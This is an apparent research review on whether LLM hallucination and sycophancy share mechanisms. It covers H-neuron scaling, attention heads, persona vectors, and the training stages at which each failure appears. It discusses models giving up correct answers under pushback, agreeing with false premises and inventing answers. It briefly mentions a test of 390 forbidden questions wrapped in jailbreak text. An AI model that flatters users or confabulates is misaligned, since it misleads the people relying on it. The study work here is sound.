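- **Misleading context.** The prompt supplies a passage with invented facts, for example about Marie Curie, and then asks about them. Answering from the passage counts as compliance.
- **Pushback.** After the model answers, the user writes, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Abandoning a right answer for a wrong one counts as compliance.
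- **Harmful requests.** The model receives 390 forbidden questions, each inside a text written to get around its safety training.

Compliance generally rose with α on all four. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of α, as the plots suggest, then raising α from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger. However, some models complied less at intermediate settings, and Gemma 3 4B yielded to pushback more at first and then less as α increased.

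This is the strongest direct case for a shared mechanism because the neurons were selected using neutral questions, with no false premises or doubting users, yet changing their activity changed how models handled both. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found their attention heads with false-premise questions and tested them on more false-premise questions.

However, although Gao and colleagues compared their classifiers with random neurons, they describe no such comparison for the scaling. Tripling the activations of a few dozen neurons could damage a model, and a damaged model might well accept a false premise, change its answers when challenged or stop following its safety training. Lower compliance at α = 0 is harder to explain as damage, though a model that writes less coherent replies may also comply less.

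The test with misleading passages is ambiguous too. It comes from FaithEval, a benchmark that measures whether a model sticks to its source, and so counts an answer that follows the passage as correct. Gao and colleagues count the same answer as over-compliance. Part of the measured effect may therefore be a greater tendency to use the prompt, which is often what the user wants, for example when asking for a summary of a student's mistaken essay.

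The most important gap is that Gao and colleagues don't report how often the models confabulated on neutral trivia questions as α changed. They have shown that the neurons predict spontaneous errors and influence induced ones, but not that the neurons also influence spontaneous errors, as a shared cause would have to.

They must have measured part of this, because they chose λ by adding the classifier's accuracy to the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed, then keeping the setting with the highest total. The procedure therefore favours neurons that can be suppressed without hurting trivia performance. This is a sensible way to choose λ, but it doesn't show whether suppressing the neurons turns wrong answers into right ones or into "I don't know".

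### Do these neurons push, or only mark a guess?

Over-compliance alone also doesn't explain why H-neurons are more active when the model answers a trivia question wrongly, since a correct answer gives the user what they asked for too. If these neurons simply drove the model to satisfy requests, they should be about as active for right answers as for wrong ones, and the classifier couldn't have used them to tell the two apart.

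The neurons might respond to the model's uncertainty. They would then predict errors without causing them, because models are more often wrong when unsure. Making them more active could lead a model to rely less on its own memory and more on the prompt, which would explain why it gives way to premises and passages in the prompt and to users who doubt its answers. Seo and colleagues found that models change their answers more readily on hard questions. Uncertainty explains the rise in harmful replies less well. The neurons might also respond to rare names or unusual topics, which are common in questions that a model gets wrong ten times out of ten.

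Another result limits what "over-compliance" can mean. Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the base version of each model. The classifiers still ranked wrong answers above right ones better than chance in all six models and on all three sets of real questions. On trivia, they scored above 0.86 for the Mistral models, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers also measured how much post-training had changed each neuron, using one minus the cosine similarity between its old and new weights. In most of the models, H-neurons had changed less than the average neuron.

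So these neurons mostly form before post-training and change little during it. A base model hasn't yet been trained to serve a user, so "compliance" is an odd description of what the neurons do at that stage. Gao and colleagues suggest that training on text prediction already rewards a fluent continuation over an admission of ignorance. That is plausible, but the test on base models measured only whether the neurons predict confabulation, and nobody amplified them in those models to see what they cause.

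### Two attempts to repeat the result

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, posted in September 2026, Huseyin Cavus, Sebin Sabu and colleagues repeated the search on two related 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version MedGemma, using the same three sets of real questions. Detection still worked. The classifier for Gemma scored 0.811 on general trivia with nine neurons and 0.974 on biomedical questions with eight, but only 0.628 on web questions.

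The team then tested whether these neurons were special. When many neurons rise and fall together, a sparse classifier needs only one of them, and its choice may be more or less arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons it selected for Gemma across the three sets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. Refitting the classifier on resampled data noticeably changed the selection. When the team replaced its penalty with one that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top-ranked neurons.

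No neuron appeared in the selections for all three question sets. General trivia and biomedical questions shared four, general trivia and web questions shared one, and biomedical and web questions shared none. Yet a classifier trained on one set still worked on the others, with scores between 0.626 and 0.868. The signal that accompanies wrong answers therefore seems to be common to these sets but spread over many neurons, with each search finding only a small sample of them. If so, "component" is too narrow a word, but a shared mechanism could still affect both kinds of falsehood.

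The intervention is harder to interpret. Silencing the nine trivia neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, and doubling their activity lowered it to 49.0%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop was specific to the selected neurons. The significance test compared the silenced model with the unchanged one, not with the random control. MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7% when the neurons were silenced and to 46.7% when their activity was doubled.

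Cavus and colleagues take this as support for a causal role. But if these neurons cause confabulation, silencing them should make the model wrong less often. A drop in accuracy could still fit that prediction if the model had begun to abstain, because the scoring counted refusals as wrong. It could equally mean that silencing the neurons slightly damaged the model, and the team acknowledges that they didn't test for a general loss of ability. They also labelled a question as hallucinated whenever none of the ten replies was right, so their "hallucinations" can include questions that the model declined. They didn't repeat the tests on false premises or pushback, so their work doesn't independently replicate the most striking part of the original.

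Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six kinds of question. Their classifiers averaged 0.783 on the kind they were trained on and only 0.563 on the others. Some classifiers' predictions were reversed on a new kind of question. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, for example, a classifier trained on questions about code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so the neurons that accompanied errors on code questions accompanied correct answers on moral ones.

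These results seem less favourable to a common signal than those of Cavus and colleagues, but the tests differ. In three of the six kinds of question, models had to judge the tone of financial news, find security flaws in code or make moral judgements. Mislabelling code isn't much like inventing a dissertation title, so a signal could be common to factual questions and absent from such tasks.

Vaddi and Vaddi addressed the gap in the original work by scaling the neurons in three models by factors from 0 to 3, using 200 new questions per subject, and comparing the effects with those of scaling random neurons. Silencing the neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activity changed it by 0.06 percentage points. Neither change was statistically significant. They conclude that the neurons reliably indicate hallucination but don't control it, at least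 when researchers change so few of them.

This is evidence against the shared-cause account, but it isn't decisive. Most of these questions offered a fixed set of answers and gave the model little chance to abstain. Vaddi and Vaddi also used a simpler contribution score, which doesn't divide by the layer's total output, so they probably selected somewhat different neurons. Still, neither follow-up found that silencing such neurons makes a model confabulate less on neutral questions.

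### Attention heads that affect deference but not factual judgement

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked the attention heads in twelve open models in two ways. One ranking was based on how much a head's output differed between prompts where the user's opinion was right and prompts where it was wrong. The other was based on how much the output differed between true and false statements that no user had endorsed. In the median model, 67% of the top heads in one ranking were also top heads in the other, whereas chance would give an overlap of about one head.

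Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while the model's accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey argues that these heads register an error and help the model resist it, and that a sycophantic model agrees even though the heads have registered the error.

Chen and colleagues, who traced users' opinions through Llama and two other models, object that comparing right and wrong opinions will find heads that respond to whether an opinion is true, regardless of who holds it. That would explain why the same heads appear in both rankings. The heads still affect sycophancy, but they may not be specific to users' opinions.

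The stable accuracy matters most for the comparison with spontaneous confabulation, because it shows that part of a model can strongly affect whether it gives in to a user without affecting how well it judges facts. But judging a statement is easier than producing an answer from memory, and Pandey didn't measure whether silencing that part made the models invent more answers. The stable accuracy also means little for Qwen3 8B, which scored 50% before and after, the score expected from guessing between true and false.

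### Are hallucination and sycophancy separate directions?

Persona vectors offer another way to compare the two failures. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors in 2025, and the traits they studied included hallucination and sycophancy. Researchers find a persona vector by subtracting average activations, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for kinds of sycophancy, but they first instruct the model to show the trait in some replies and avoid it in others. A second model checks that the replies follow the instructions.

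To strengthen a trait with its vector *v*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, change the activations *h* as follows:

*h* → *h* + *c* × μ × *v*/‖*v*‖,

where μ is the typical length of the activations in that layer. At *c* = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits from Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Hallucination and sycophancy were among the traits that steering strengthened most, and neither was a default trait of the models. Both therefore have directions that can be used for steering, but that alone doesn't show how the two directions are related.

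The hallucination vector is derived from replies in which the model follows an instruction to make things up, whereas a model that gives the wrong title for Kalai's dissertation has received no such instruction. The vector may therefore capture how a model plays the part of a fabricator, and it measures even that loosely. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compared vector scores with how strongly a prompt asked for each trait. The strength of the request accounted for 34% of the variation in hallucination scores, about 56% for sycophancy and 73% to 90% for traits such as formality.

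Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, compared the two failures more directly. They built separate directions for each failure in two models and measured how little the two sets of attention heads overlapped. The separation was 85.71% in Gemma 3 12B and 97.62% in MedGemma 1.5 4B.

These figures provide little evidence about spontaneous confabulation. In one of the paper's examples of a "hallucination" question, the user claims that a patient is under Endocrinology when the record says Medicine, and tells the model that its answer is wrong. In the matching "sycophancy" question, the user makes the same claim and demands agreement, so both questions are attempts to induce a falsehood. Small sets of heads from a large model are also likely to overlap little by chance, so a high separation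 score needs a comparison, such as the repeated selection of weights by Shapira and colleagues.

Even two perpendicular directions could feed the same mechanism. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) gives evidence that very different directions can have similar effects on a model's behavior. Steering models with directions for critical characters achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy achieved by a direction built for that purpose, even though the character directions had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.17 with the purpose-built one.

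Training on one trait and measuring the other is a better test because it doesn't depend on how researchers define the directions. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned on sycophantic examples, their scores on a set of misalignment tests rose by less than five percentage points. One of those tests was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. If learning to agree with users strengthened a general disregard for truth, a larger rise would be likely. But TruthfulQA is an indirect test of fabrication, because it measures whether models repeat common errors more than whether they invent new ones. A full answer would also require training a model to fabricate and measuring how readily it defers to users.

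### The same equations for two failures

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that sycophancy and hallucination have the same structure. They treat the model as an agent that learns from approval but has an oversimplified view of what earns it.

Suppose it can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Agreement really earns approval with probability *p*ₐ and correction with probability *p*꜀. The agent can't represent these as two independent numbers. It assumes that if agreement earns approval with probability θ, correction must earn it with probability 1 − θ. If it agrees in a share π of its replies, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

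θ = π*p*ₐ + (1 − π)(1 − *p*꜀).

It prefers to agree when θ is above one half.

Suppose agreement earns approval 60% of the time and correction 80%. An agent that knew these rates would always correct the user. But an agent that always agrees (π = 1) learns θ = 0.6 and keeps agreeing, while one that always corrects learns θ = 0.2 and keeps correcting. The tipping point is π = 0.75, so an agent that starts out agreeing more often than that keeps agreeing, even though correction earns more approval. If both approval rates are below one half, the agent can alternate between agreeing and correcting. It is certain to settle on correction only if correction earns approval more than half the time and agreement less than half.

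To model hallucination, Xu and colleagues replace agreement with a fluent falsehood and correction with a true answer that may sound less confident. The agent now mistakes fluency, rather than agreement, for accuracy. The equations stay the same, and they call the result a conceptual generalisation rather than a new theorem.

The shared form suggests that rewarding truth slightly more than falsehood during training may not be enough in either case. But it doesn't imply a shared circuit, because the theory concerns approval and choices and would apply equally well to a model that handled each failure with different neurons.

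The theory proposed by Xu and colleagues even allows one failure without the other, because the probabilities for agreement and correction are separate from those for fluent falsehood and truth. A developer could penalise agreement with false beliefs so heavily that the agent always corrects them, but still reward fluent inventions, so the agent would keep hallucinating. To describe a single mechanism, the theory would need one value of θ that governs both choices, which Xu and colleagues don't assume. Their account also starts with rewards, but base models already produce falsehoods without receiving any.

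### An experiment that would decide the matter

To test whether one mechanism causes both failures, researchers would need to select neurons using one kind of falsehood and measure the effect on both kinds. They could select one set of neurons using neutral questions that a model repeatedly answers wrongly, excluding abstentions, and another using questions that it answers correctly until someone adds a false premise, a wrong belief or pushback. Then they would silence and amplify each set in the same model, recording correct answers, falsehoods and abstentions separately.

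If silencing the neurons from neutral questions has a real effect, the explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Questions about facts the model lacks | Induced errors about facts it knows |
|---|---|---|
| One tendency to over-comply | Fewer inventions, more "I don't know" | Fewer falsehoods, mostly replaced by right answers |
| Separate mechanisms | Fewer inventions, more "I don't know" | Little change |
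| Different causes, but a shared last step of committing to an answer | Fewer inventions, more "I don't know" | Fewer falsehoods, often replaced by abstentions |
| Neurons that only register uncertainty | Little change | Possibly fewer falsehoods |

The reverse test is to silence the neurons identified from induced errors. If one tendency drives both kinds of confabulation, this should also reduce invented answers to neutral questions. Shapira and colleagues ran a similar test by removing weights, but they didn't count abstentions.

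*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which studies neurons linked to invented references, offers a good basic design for testing H-neurons. The researchers silence the neurons, amplify them, and repeat the silencing with five random sets of the same size. They check every new reference, and the model always chooses its most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain a difference. A test of H-neurons would also need random sets that are normally about as active as the selected ones, because silencing nearly inactive neurons would probably change little. It should include ordinary tasks, such as arithmetic and summarising, to detect general damage. It should also include true corrections from users, which a model ought to accept.

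Gao and colleagues could begin with the trivia runs they used to choose λ, which already include replies with the H-neurons silenced. Sorting the failures into wrong answers and abstentions would show whether the neurons affect spontaneous confabulation.

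## At which stage of training each failure appears

A developer who wants to stop a model from agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, or from inventing dissertation titles, needs to know which stage of training produced the tendency. If it came from people's ratings of replies, better ratings might be enough. If the base model already had it, better ratings would only keep post-training from making it worse, and the developer would also need examples that train against it or different pretraining text.

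Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good replies and continues with preference training on ratings. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. A few developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage, so researchers can give every checkpoint the same test.

### What people's ratings reward

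Most researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy, largely because of Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, the first analysis of how human preference data rewards agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data on helpfulness, in which people had marked the better reply. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature mattered:

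P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. The weight α measures the feature's influence, and σ turns the sum into a probability.

The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6%. People also favoured truthful replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined Anthropic's data and two other datasets. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate.

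Sharma's team also tested the scoring model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. The test favoured the sycophantic replies, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a similar scoring model.

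It is less clear that this scoring model made Claude 2 more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly slanted its feedback to suit users and repeated their mistakes. But when the researchers used the same scoring model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude model, repeated mistakes and agreement with wrong answers fell. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so some of the cause must lie earlier in training.

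### Two studies of earlier checkpoints

In October 2026, two teams reported tests of those earlier stages. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model but has its own post-training.

They argue that counting changed answers mixes up how strongly a claim moves a model and how firmly the model held its answer. They therefore measured the lead of the right answer over the suggested one, as a difference in log-probability:

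push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim.

A model can switch to a suggested answer only if the suggestion shifts the difference in log-probability between the two answers by at least the original answer's lead. Suppose a base model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.2, a lead of about 1.1 in natural-log units, while the finished model gives them 0.95 and 0.01, a lead of about 4.6. A claim that shifts both models by 2 towards Sydney changes the base model's answer but not the finished model's.

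Post-training made the typical lead about two to twenty times larger. But every base model already responded to claims in the prompt, and gave a professor's claim more weight than one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four sets of questions, the base and released models agreed on the order in 196 of 200 cases. Yao and colleagues conclude that base models already treat a claim in the prompt as evidence and weigh it by who makes it. That fits the explanation of sycophancy as in-context updating, since nobody had trained these base models to win approval. The effect in base models was small, however. Mentioning an option made the model favour it, and an endorsement from a professor or the user added only about one more unit of log-odds.

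When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", three of the four base models mostly kept their correct answers, and the fourth, OLMo 2, stopped giving usable replies. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly and 6% to 52% of those they held most firmly. The tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it kept growing until release.

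Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, covered far more of the training process, testing 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, including 504 checkpoints from pretraining. They wrote the model's first answer themselves so that it was the same for every checkpoint. In one item, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, the assistant's prewritten answer calls this wrong, and the user replies that it was acceptable. The researchers measured how much more often the verdict changed after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark.

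In most lineages, this kind of yielding appeared before post-training, though at different times:

- In OLMo 3 7B, the extra rate of changed verdicts rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when its developers added instruction data late in pretraining.
- K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available checkpoint.
- Apertus 8B stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, when its figure rose from 10 to 27 points.

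Between base and release, the figure rose in some lineages and fell in others, with a median change of 11 points.

Some sycophancy is usually present after pretraining, although "pretraining" now often includes assistant-like replies. The two teams differ on how readily base models give way in conversation, but they also used different tests. A model may more readily abandon a verdict that somebody else wrote than an answer it chose itself, and in Huang and Cai's main measure the user who disagrees names an alternative. When Yao's team named an alternative after the model had answered, the Llama base model switched to it about half the time.

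Post-training also largely determined which questions a model yields to pressure on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for the released Tülu 3 8B, after allowing for verdicts that change without pressure. Using results from the model's own preference-training checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, compared with 19% for results from another model with the same base. Two models with the same base and similar average scores can therefore need different corrective examples.

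### Evidence that post-training creates most of it

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about base models. The study used seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer and worked examples with wrong labels. The table shows how many times each model switched from a right answer to the one the cue favoured.

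| Model | Base | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Qwen2.5 may be an exception because its developers used earlier assistant models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. For the others, the counts may overstate the difference between the base and released models, since a model can only abandon answers it got right without the cue. OLMo 2 abandoned 5.3% of such answers as a base model and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, an elevenfold rise, compared with a 25-fold difference in the counts for the base and released models.

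Gupta and colleagues also looked for a direction in the activations that separates cases where a model gave in to the cue from cases where it resisted. In the released models, this direction scored 0.20 to 0.31 above chance on new datasets, where a perfect score would be 0.5 above. Most base models gave in too rarely for the same test, so the team checked whether the base models' activations could predict which prompts the released model would give in to. They subtracted the score for the same questions without the cue, because some questions may be harder than others. In the four base models other than Qwen2.5, the difference was only 0.01 to 0.09.

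The user's suggested answer was the clearest exception, at 0.17 in those base models, compared with an average of 0.03 for five other kinds of cue. So the base models represent a user's suggestion, even if it seldom changes their answers. Post-training strengthens this signal and changes its direction. The old and new directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10. Subtracting the new direction from the released models' activations corrected 7% to 20% of the errors that the cues had caused.

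The conflict between the two papers is unresolved. Yao and colleagues suggest that it arises because one paper counts changed answers and the other measures push, but this does not account for the results. Larger leads should make released models change their answers less often than base models. Yao's team found this for claims placed before the question, whereas Gupta's team found that released models changed their answers far more often. Differences in prompt format could matter, but Yao's team tried both plain text and a chat format and found that the format neither created nor removed the behaviour.

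The results for pushback also depend on what the user says. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model lineages on mathematical and medical questions, using increasingly elaborate rebuttals that eventually cited sources. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer, in percent.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
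|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

The base models yielded the most here. They may be easily swayed by something that looks like an argument, though a bare objection has little effect on them. Their replies were also more often malformed, which makes their scores less reliable.

Yang and colleagues ran two more tests, on opinions and on personal advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. They conclude that efforts to prevent sycophancy should begin with the choice of data for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. There were 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference training examples. But other companies' finished models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Those models had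 already been through preference training, so human ratings may have influenced the examples indirectly.

### When invented answers appear

Spontaneous errors also start in pretraining, as the statistical account predicts, but post-training can add more. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested a long-standing suspicion that teaching a model new facts encourages it to make others up. They asked a base version of Google's PaLM 2 each question 170 times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

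The model learned unknown facts slowly, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it learned them. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *k* − 8.3 × *u*,

where *k* and *u* are the known and unknown facts the model had learned, as shares of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of it should cost about four points. In the experiment, accuracy on such a set fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

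The damage extended to facts the model had known well. After full training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had originally answered correctly every time, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. Many of the new errors therefore did not come from gaps in the base model's knowledge. The fine-tuned model answered every question, so its lost accuracy came from wrong answers rather than abstentions.

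*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) points to interference between similar facts as the cause of hallucinations after fine-tuning, whereas Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was learning to give answers it had no basis for. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model began to make errors about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect, even when it learned many facts like this. If the model had learned to make things up, the code names should have done similar harm. Freezing some of the weights protected the old facts, but the model then failed to learn the new ones.

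Preference training can also make invented answers more confident. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their released versions on 22,267 factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate rose from 44.7% in the base model to 54.4% in the released version. Its confident errors, those with an average token probability of at least 0.95, rose from 38 to 596, and across the five models such errors became 10 to 35 times as common. The chat format accounts for some of this increase, but in the three models tested without it, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. In a Llama 3.1 lineage with checkpoints after each stage, supervised fine-tuning narrowed the range of likely answers, and preference training then increased the margin by which wrong answers outranked the alternatives.

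Reinforcement learning can make models less likely to abstain. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports that it cut refusals of unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80% in some cases. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored these refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model its own false statements. A model working out which mountain is the highest might place Everest in Arizona, correct itself and give the right answer. The reward depends only on the answer, but training reinforces the whole text, including the mistake. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) collected such false statements from six open models and turned them into multiple-choice questions. After training, the models picked the false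 statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. Whether the model had retracted the statement made almost no difference. The other options were also made up, so the test doesn't show that a model would choose the false statement over the truth.

### The two timelines side by side

Both failures can exist before post-training, and supervised fine-tuning can worsen both. Training on new facts can damage a model's recall, even if no example agrees with a mistaken user. Examples that do agree could teach the model to defer to users even if they contain no new facts, so removing unfamiliar facts from the training data would not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

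Preference training may move the two failures in opposite directions. It reduced yielding to pushback in Tülu 3, but made wrong answers more confident in the Llama 3.1 lineage that Huang and colleagues followed, which has the same sequence of stages and may be Tülu 3 itself. We would not expect this if both failures came from a single tendency to over-comply. Larger leads could explain part of both changes, since they make a model more confident in its errors and less likely to yield. But they can't explain all of the drop in yielding, because Yao and colleagues found less yielding in Tülu 3 at every level of certainty. None of these studies measured both failures on the same facts at every stage of one lineage, which a proper comparison would require.

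### Present, amplified or removable

The claim that sycophancy comes from pretraining could mean that base models are capable of it, that post-training doesn't increase it, or that post-training can't remove it. Each interpretation requires different evidence, and the same is true of the claim that invented answers come from pretraining.

Tests on base models can only show that the capacity exists. The H-neuron classifiers, for example, also detected wrong answers in base models, but we can't infer from that how often a finished model will invent one. A base model may also show a capacity very rarely, as when the Llama base model followed a misleading cue only 11 times.

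To show that a training stage amplifies a failure, researchers have to compare checkpoints from before and after that stage, and the result depends on what they count. Huang and colleagues found that for Llama 3.1, the number of errors rose by about a fifth, while the number of highly confident errors rose nearly sixteenfold. A stage that amplifies errors under one recipe may not do so under another, as the opposite trends in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 show.

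Testing whether post-training could remove a failure requires experiments that change the training. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know", the share of test questions the model answered wrongly fell from 57% to about 22%, though the share it answered correctly also fell, from 43% to 36%. The experiment began with a base model that already made these errors, so they could be reduced even though they arose before post-training.

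Sharma and colleagues ran a related test on sycophancy without retraining. They instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used a scoring model to pick one. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 scoring model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A hypothetical scorer that always scored truthful replies higher would have picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the replies was truthful. Preference training with better scores might therefore reduce sycophancy that began at an earlier stage, even in models where the current scores add none.

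## What a model's knowledge and confidence reveal about each kind

Whether a confabulation counts as induced or spontaneous depends on the prompt. To choose a remedy, a developer may also need to know whether the model could have given the right answer and how confident it was in the wrong one.

Errors made despite knowledge are those where the model could have given the right answer, and the rest are errors from ignorance. In experiments, it is fairly common for an induced error to come from ignorance or a spontaneous one to occur despite knowledge, so classifying errors by knowledge adds information beyond whether they were induced or spontaneous. How common these cases are depends heavily on how researchers decide that a model knows something.

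### How to tell whether a model knows a fact

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) put each question to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B six times, always after three worked examples. They took the model's most probable answer once and sampled with some randomness the other five times. They counted a model as knowing the fact if it was right all six times and as ignorant of it if it was wrong all six times, and set aside the few questions in between. *HACK*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports that Llama answered 66% of general trivia questions correctly every time, 3% sometimes and 31% never.

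They then changed the text before the question to try to make the models fail on facts the models knew. One version was an instruction to be entirely factual, and another was a request for help written in the voice of some character. A third was a story about two students, Alice and Bob, in which Bob, the weaker one, answers the questions and needs only half marks to pass. The last was three question-and-answer pairs with false answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H. The table shows how often the models got known facts wrong, as a range across the three models.

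| Text before the question | General trivia | Questions from web searches |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be factual | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Request in a character's voice | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Story about Alice and Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three false question-and-answer pairs | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Only the last version contains false answers, and they concern other questions. The errors in the other versions are mostly spontaneous, and the model makes them despite knowing the answer. For example, when instructed to be truthful, Llama changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Some of these errors may instead have occurred because the knowledge test included three worked examples and these versions included only one. The false question-answer pairs in the last version may also work differently from a user's false claim,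 since a model given three wrong answers may continue the pattern.

Instructing Llama to be factual made it fail on about 5% of the trivia questions it knew the answers to, or 3.5% of all the questions. If it also failed on the 31% it never got right, it knew the answer in about one in ten of its errors. Kim and colleagues found a far higher share by counting a fact as accessible if any rewording of the question drew a correct answer. At least one of ten paraphrases did so for 62% of the errors made by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

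Their question sets differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the test. For the median question in that 62%, only about one version in six produced a right answer with Gemma, and one in eight with Llama. A model that is right so rarely may have stored the fact weakly, or it may be choosing among a few plausible answers and occasionally picking the right one.

### Which errors respond to correction

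If a model has stored the right answer, it should be possible to get the model to give it without supplying new facts. Simhi and colleagues tried adding an instruction to be factual and precise, regardless of what was wrong with the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, but only 1% to 3% of the errors from ignorance. It corrected about half of the errors that followed the false pairs in Mistral, but only 9% to 15% of them in Gemma.

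The comparison favours errors despite knowledge because of how the researchers selected them. The model had been right under one prompt and wrong under another, so almost any third prompt would probably restore some right answers, whereas the errors from ignorance had already persisted through six attempts. The new instruction closely resembles the one that produced the errors in the first row of the table, yet it corrected 17% to 34% of those. Replacing it with an irrelevant sentence would show how much of the gain comes from merely changing the prompt.

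*HACK* reports a steering test that shifted the activations of 48 attention heads away from their average on wrong answers and towards their average on factual ones. On general trivia, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer and 5% to 7% of those they made from ignorance. The same selection effect may explain part of this gap, but the gap appeared in all three models and under every prompt tested. None of these prompts contained the false pairs, so the result mainly concerns spontaneous errors.

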